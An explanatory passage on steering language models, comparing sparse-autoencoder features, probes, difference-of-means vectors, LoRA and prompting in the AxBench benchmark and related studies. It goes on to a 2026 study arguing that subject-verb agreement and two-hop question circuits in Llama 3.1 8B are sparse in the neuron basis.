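Testing whether features are a good way to steer takes more than a few striking examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 2 and 9 billion weights. They took the concepts from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. For methods that needed examples, another language model wrote texts with each concept, and each method used 144 examples per concept.

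To test steering, they gave the models ordinary instructions and tried to make the concept appear in the answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore gets no credit for output that mentions the concept but is gibberish.

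They also tested how well each method detected the concept in a text. The measure is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over both models and all the layers tested:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
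| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction of a probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Simple methods outperformed the autoencoder on both tests. In head-to-head steering comparisons, the difference of averages beat the autoencoder feature 58.7 percent of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

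The table also shows the gap between encoding and use again, this time on a large scale. The probe's direction detected concepts nearly as well as the best method but was among the worst at steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept, instead of the one whose description matched it, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoder's weakness to the automatic descriptions, which often capture particular words and miss more abstract meanings. If a feature's description is wrong, steering with that feature will not produce the described concept, even if the feature works perfectly. *AxBench* did not test single neurons, so it does not show whether directions are better than neurons. *CLaS-Bench* did test neurons, and they scored only a few points below a difference of averages at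 controlling the output language.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better descriptions would help. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions by topic, and looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely active in others. They dropped features that hardly affected the output, kept the 50 best matches and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B, choosing the steering strength separately for each feature.

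On topics from several of the forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting. Dropping the check on whether a feature affected the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen purely by correlation also controlled the output, which surprised the researchers.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on the 500 *AxBench* concepts, while the features were scored on topics the researchers chose because a feature matched them well. The new topics were probably also easier, since prompting did better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the features nearly caught up with prompting in the rating for the presence of the concept, which easier topics alone would not explain. They still call feature steering controlled damage and see its main use in research, as a causal test of what a feature represents.

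### The case for neurons

Wu and Arora, who led the work on *AxBench*, later questioned whether researchers had needed to abandon neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a model's behavior on a task. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons should be much larger than one made of autoencoder features.

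They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they had 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the subject's number for finding the circuit, and 40 other pairs for testing it. The measure m is how much higher the model scores the right verb form than the wrong one. A circuit C is faithful if the model still works when everything outside C is set to its average:

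faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

If the full model favors the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6 and a fully ablated model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should then do no better than a fully ablated one.

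Earlier comparisons with autoencoder features treated the compressed output of each feed-forward block as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the longer list of numbers inside the block, where the activation function gives each axis a special status. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second change concerned how they chose the neurons. Ablating each in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated each neuron's importance as

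(its activation − its activation on the paired sentence) × slope

The slope is how fast m changes with the neuron's activation. The usual method averages slopes from several points between the two sentences, which is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead computed the slope once, treating the model's nonlinear steps as linear for that sentence, but still tested the circuits on the real model. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and they matched the autoencoder features. Neurons also did well when the researchers searched for circuits without paired sentences.

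Neurons also require no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error, whereas an autoencoder only approximates a hidden state. Arora and colleagues suggest that recent model designs may favor sparse neurons, for example by sending each input through only some of the feed-forward blocks.

Their second experiment used 50 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For this question, the method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's most probable answer, generally in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas"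 group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

Changing the activation of a single neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of the 50 questions. The neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

The experiments show that a few hundred neurons can account for a behavior, but not that each neuron represents one thing. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. A polysemantic neuron can still have one clear effect within a single kind of question, because its other meanings never come up. But it would be a poor choice for steering the model in general, because changing it would also affect unrelated text. Arora and colleagues tested neuron 8079 only on questions about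 capitals. They concede that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways of grouping them.
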